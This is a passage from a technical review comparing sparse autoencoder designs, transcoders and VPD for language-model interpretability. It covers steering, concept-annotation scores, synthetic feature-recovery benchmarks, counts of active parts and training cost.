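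Most latents steer poorly, so Wang and colleagues also looked for the ones that steer well. They amplified one latent at a time, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the latents that caused large changes in either direction. This selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and about doubled it on the other two models, but the scores were still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

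After this selection, tau fell to 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22, so the interpretability score no longer predicted which SAE steered better. Part of the drop may come from the procedure, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which favors lucky results. The interpretability score also still covered randomly chosen latents, while the new steering score covered the selected ones. An SAE that steers poorly could still be good for other uses, such as detecting a topic, which depends on the encoder.

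### Comparing latents with human annotations

Image datasets in which people have labelled many attributes of each picture allow a more direct test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used such labels to score SAEs trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. The method treats each latent as on or off for an image and compares the result with a human label such as "striped belly".

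$F_1$ measures the match. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled images on which the latent fires). Suppose ten images show a striped belly. One latent fires on five of them and nowhere else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its $F_1$ is 0.67. A second latent fires on four of the other five and on one image without stripes. If a firing of either latent counts as a detection, precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 0.9.

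Klotz and colleagues build such groups by picking the latent that best matches the label, setting aside the images it already covers, and picking the latent that best matches the rest. They repeat this until $F_1$ no longer improves. This gives an SAE credit for a concept that has split across several latents. Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a label by chance, so an adjusted version of the score subtracts the score that the same procedure gives an untrained SAE.

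A latent can match a label for the wrong reason, for example by firing on a background common to striped birds. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped. With that change, the latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off, and a second score measures how reliably they do.

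In sanity checks by Klotz and colleagues, only these two scores reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably when an attribute changed, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes.

Applying the method to language models would require reliable labels for a wide range of concepts and pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. The method also gives no credit for a latent that represents a concept the model uses but no annotator labeled, although finding such concepts is one of the main reasons for training SAEs without labels.

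## How the methods compare in accuracy and interpretability

A decomposition's scores depend on the language model, the layer, the training data and the L0, and changing any of these can affect the scores more than changing the method. Comparisons are therefore most informative when one team trains all the methods on the same model and data. Researchers have done this for the main SAE designs and for VPD against transcoders.

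### SAE designs on language models

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order for all of them. They tested seven designs: L1, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and p-annealing, whose penalty starts as L1 and gradually becomes more like a count of active latents. They trained each design at three sizes and six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. Except where noted, the results below are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

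The designs differed clearly in loss recovered at an L0 below 100. BatchTopK recovered the most, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the designs were almost equal except for p-annealing and L1, which still recovered less.

The designs ranked differently on interpretability than on reconstruction. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the benchmark's eight scores: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Above 200, they often lost this lead. L1 SAEs trailed every other design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but above an L0 of 200 they had the best single-latent probing scores. The p-annealing SAEs had less absorption than gated SAEs but recovered less of the loss. A design chosen for reconstruction alone could therefore be worse for probing or editing.

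Only two of the five scores, RAVEL and absorption, are good evidence of Matryoshka SAEs' lead. Chanin's later audit found SCR and TPP unreliable, and the probing scores were too close together to separate the designs well. The lead on absorption is large, but that test covers only the first letters of words. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

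Chance differences between training runs may also have affected the ranking. Seven designs, three sizes, six values of L0 and two language models make 252 combinations, so most combinations probably had only one run. JumpReLU might have ranked higher with more training, because all the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, about a quarter of what JumpReLU's original training method seems to need.

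The best L0 depended on the score. A lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, but RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, and absorption became rarer as L0 rose. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, while *Sparse but Wrong* estimates about 200 for the same model. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend comparing new designs at several values of L0, because a single value may favor one design.

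### Recovery of known features

None of these scores directly measures whether an SAE has found the features that the language model uses. Synthetic activations allow a direct check because their features are known.

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. Features occurred independently. In one version of the data, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies had a long tail, ranging from one input in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both numbers matched the data.

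On the long-tailed data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of its 3,200 features were matched at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The SAEs recovered almost only frequent features from the long-tailed data. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 8% of features account for 55% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. TopK's correct latents therefore covered far more of the activity than the other designs' did, but its explained variance was no higher. The other SAEs must have made up the difference with latents that mix several features.

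Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict sparsity limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The data also suit a fixed $k$, since the number of active features has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of only about 4.5. They think the advantage is an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, and the same was true of the other designs. But this is weak evidence against TopK, since those scores may not improve even when the learned directions do.

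### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data with more of the structure that researchers expect in language. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only if a general one such as "animal" is. Features directly under the same general one, such as "dog" and "bird", never occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

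The comparison covers five designs, each trained at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random starts per value. The first of two scores is the average cosine similarity between paired latents and features, as in Chanin's audit. The second is the $F_1$ of each latent as a detector of its closest feature.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, although they explained relatively little variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly on every measure. The same general pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations between features, their frequencies or the depth of the trees. One exception was that L1 SAEs learned the most accurate directions when each feature's strength varied widely.

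The best Matryoshka SAEs reached an $F_1$ of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The assumption behind SAEs that features are directions holds in this data, so it cannot explain the gap.

The fifth design, matching pursuit, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both measures of feature recovery. It is like a TopK SAE that chooses its latents one at a time. At each step it picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. This search is more thorough than the one a single encoder layer performs, and it could avoid mistakes like the missed red in the colour example.

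The extra search also lets the SAE fit noise. Suppose the SAE has already accounted for every real feature, and the remaining error points in a random direction. Among 4,096 random latents, the best match removes about 5% of the remaining squared error in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. When there are many latents relative to the number of dimensions, a latent can reduce the error even if its feature is absent.

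Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this effect when they reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and every design except matching pursuit explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its latents matched the true features less well.

### Why the synthetic rankings disagree

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data and got a different ranking. The table shows explained variance, followed by the average cosine similarity between features and their closest matches.

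| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897, 0.644 | 0.947, 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844, 0.441 | 0.889, 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799, 0.322 | 0.891, 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773, 0.309 | 0.840, 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here but first in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They did not test plain TopK, so their results neither support nor contradict TopK's lead.

Differences in the data can explain why Matryoshka did poorly in the first experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. The features in that experiment had no hierarchy, so the shortened dictionaries had no general latents to protect. The features were also more crowded, with the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour averaging about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The rarest features occurred once in 316,000 inputs, while the lowest base rate in SynthSAEBench is one in 2,000.

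These differences cannot explain the second experiment, which used the same data as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Training settings are a more likely cause. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their first experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's starting threshold and bandwidth for synthetic data and gave each Matryoshka prefix its own auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents. This loss improved the Matryoshka SAEs, especially at low L0, where many of their latents otherwise died. The L0 values also differed, and 100 is about three times the true average of 34.

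Korznikov and colleagues probably also used more than 4,096 latents or averaged over latents instead of features. When four perpendicular features share one latent, their average cosine with it is at most 0.5. An SAE with 4,096 latents could therefore average only about 0.5 over 16,384 features, far below TopK's 0.825.

The second experiment also weakens their argument that reconstruction is a poor guide to feature recovery. The four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by average cosine at an L0 of 20, and in nearly the same order at an L0 of 100. Reconstruction seems to be a fair guide only in some conditions, and researchers working on a language model cannot tell whether those conditions hold.

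### Counting active parts

L0 values are easy to compare across SAEs because an active latent is the same kind of object in each one. A VPD subcomponent is a different unit, a linear piece of one weight matrix. An MLP has two matrices with neurons between them, so a path through it needs at least one subcomponent from each matrix, as well as the neurons. A transcoder latent has its own nonlinear function, so a set of latents replaces the layer's neurons.

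Bushnaq and colleagues counted active parts in three ways when they compared VPD with transcoders on their four-layer language model. The first count is the number of active latents per layer for transcoders, or active subcomponents per weight matrix for VPD. The second is the number of active parts that contribute to each MLP's output. The third is the number of parameters in the active parts.

The table applies these counts to an invented case with ten active latents in each layer, or ten active subcomponents in each MLP matrix. It uses the dimensions of the four-layer model, which has 768-entry activation vectors and 3,072 neurons per MLP.

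| Method | Per layer or matrix | Per MLP output | Parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 10 | 10 | 15,360 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 10 | 25 | 26,880 |
| VPD | 10 | 20 | 76,800 |

A latent in a per-layer transcoder has 768 numbers for reading and 768 for writing. A VPD subcomponent has 768 at one end and 3,072 at the other, 2.5 times the latent's total. In the cross-layer transcoder, ten latents contribute to the first MLP's output and 40 to the fourth's, for an average of 25. The three methods are equal on the first count, but on the third count VPD's figure is five times the per-layer transcoder's.

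Other comparisons need similar adjustments. VPD's average of 205 active subcomponents covers the attention and MLP matrices of all four layers, while an SAE's L0 usually covers one place in one layer. The 1,041 edges that Edge Pruning kept in CodeLlama-13B are a fixed set for a whole task, so their count is not comparable with a per-input average.

A fair count of active components covers the same part of the model for each method and uses a stated cutoff for what is active. It also accounts for each component's size and every layer it writes to. Researchers should report what the count leaves out, such as the original neurons and the remainder in VPD, or the reconstruction error in an SAE.

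### VPD against transcoders

The VPD paper compares its own method with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, which were trained for the comparison using BatchTopK. It measures how much cross-entropy loss rises when all four MLPs are replaced at once. When each method used its standard training loss, VPD raised cross-entropy less for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them.

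Comparing the methods with these standard losses favours VPD, because only VPD trains on the model's final output, which the test also uses. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained additional transcoders on the KL divergence of the final output, with $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32.

When transcoders replace several layers, each one can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate transcoders on original and altered inputs, and trained others by replacing one layer at a time. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, for per-layer transcoders and for VPD, which kept every subcomponent with an importance above 0.

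| Training | All layers, original inputs | All layers, altered inputs | One layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 | – |
| Transcoders on altered inputs | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best | – |
| Transcoders one layer at a time | – | 0.56–0.99 | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD loses its general advantage over transcoders when the transcoders are trained and tested on original inputs. At $k = 16$, these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. When only one layer was replaced, the best transcoders raised the loss by about half as much as VPD, or less.

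But the transcoders did badly when the inputs differed from those in training. A transcoder trained on inputs altered by earlier transcoders can learn to correct their errors. For example, the first layer might output 10 while its transcoder outputs 8, and the second layer might pass its input on unchanged. The second transcoder can learn to multiply its input by 1.25, which gives the right answer of 10. If it receives the correct input of 10, it outputs 12.5. The pair reproduces the layers' final output, but the second transcoder does not do what the second layer does.

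VPD is more stable partly because its training masks random subsets of the weight matrices, and so includes both original and altered inputs. Training transcoders on a mixture of the two might make them more stable as well, but the experiment did not test this. VPD's losses are higher here than the 0.23 nats in the main evaluation, which masked all 24 matrices in the same way. The two evaluations must therefore differ in some other way, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

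Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, where guessing scores 20%, to compare interpretability. VPD's score improved greatly when they counted a subcomponent as active only if its importance was above 0.1. VPD was then competitive with transcoders trained on activations and better than those trained on the final output. The cutoff seems reasonable, because subcomponents below it contribute little to the output. BatchTopK also removes weak activations, so VPD would have been at a disadvantage without a cutoff.

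The result may not hold for other models, since VPD scored no better than chance in the ASPD comparison on Gemma-2-2B. Each team found that its own method did well, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either team's.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared how the methods behave when the dictionary grows or the random seed changes. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000, which suggests that many had split. The figure for VPD was 2.7%, but poor matching between its runs weakens the comparison.

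Transcoders trained on activations were much more consistent across seeds than VPD. The average cosine similarity between closest matches was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, compared with about 0.5 for VPD's read and write vectors. Training the transcoders on the final output instead lowered their averages to 0.44 and 0.35, so the output loss may account for much of VPD's inconsistency.

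### Training cost

The sources measure training compute differently, so only rough comparisons are possible. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on about 13 billion tokens, about 26 times as many as each SAE, to decompose a language model at least 30 times smaller than Gemma-2-2B.

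VPD also needs more computation per token than SAE training, relative to the size of the target model. Training an SAE on activations takes one forward pass through the language model up to the chosen layer, and gradients pass only through the SAE. VPD runs the whole model forward and backward several times per step and also trains its large importance network.

SAE training methods differ modestly in compute, with gated and Matryoshka training adding about 50% at most. Synthetic tests take much less compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each SAE in 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, which made it practical to repeat every setting five times.

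### The methods side by side

The evidence in the last column comes from different models and tests, so the table does not rank the methods from top to bottom.

| Method | What it zeroes | How L0 is set | Known failure | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | Latents with weak signals | Indirectly, by the penalty weight | Shrinks activations and learns worse directions | Last on loss recovered in SAEBench, but best on single-latent probing above an L0 of 200 |
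| Gated SAE | Latents whose gate is shut | Indirectly, by the penalty weight | Most latents die without an extra loss term | About half the L0 of L1 SAEs at equal loss recovered |
| JumpReLU SAE | Latents below their own learned threshold | By the penalty weight or a target | Slow to train with the original method | Close to BatchTopK in SynthSAEBench |
| TopK SAE | All but the $k$ largest latents on each input | Exactly, by $k$ | Mixes features if $k$ is too low | Recovered 43% of long-tailed synthetic features, against 7–9% for three other designs |
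| BatchTopK SAE | All but the largest activations in a batch | On average, by $k$ | Mixes features if $k$ is too low | First on loss recovered in SAEBench below an L0 of 100 |
| Matryoshka SAE | The same as BatchTopK | On average, by $k$ | Worse reconstruction, and dead latents at low L0 | Far less absorption on Gemma-2-2B, and best feature recovery in SynthSAEBench |
| Matching pursuit SAE | Latents not chosen in $k$ steps | At most $k$ | Fits noise from overlapping features | Most variance explained in SynthSAEBench, with poor feature recovery |
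| Hard-concrete gates | Existing weights, units or edges | By a penalty or target, usually once per task | Different seeds give different circuits | More faithful circuits than ACDC or EAP on GPT-2 at equal sparsity |
| Stochastic ablation (SPD) | Random amounts of unimportant subcomponents | Indirectly, by the importance penalty | Misses rare but damaging combinations | Recovered known mechanisms in toy models |
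| Adversarial ablation (VPD) | Damaging combinations of unimportant subcomponents | Indirectly, by the importance penalties | Fails under strong attacks and varies between seeds | Better trade-off than transcoders under standard losses, but not under matched ones |
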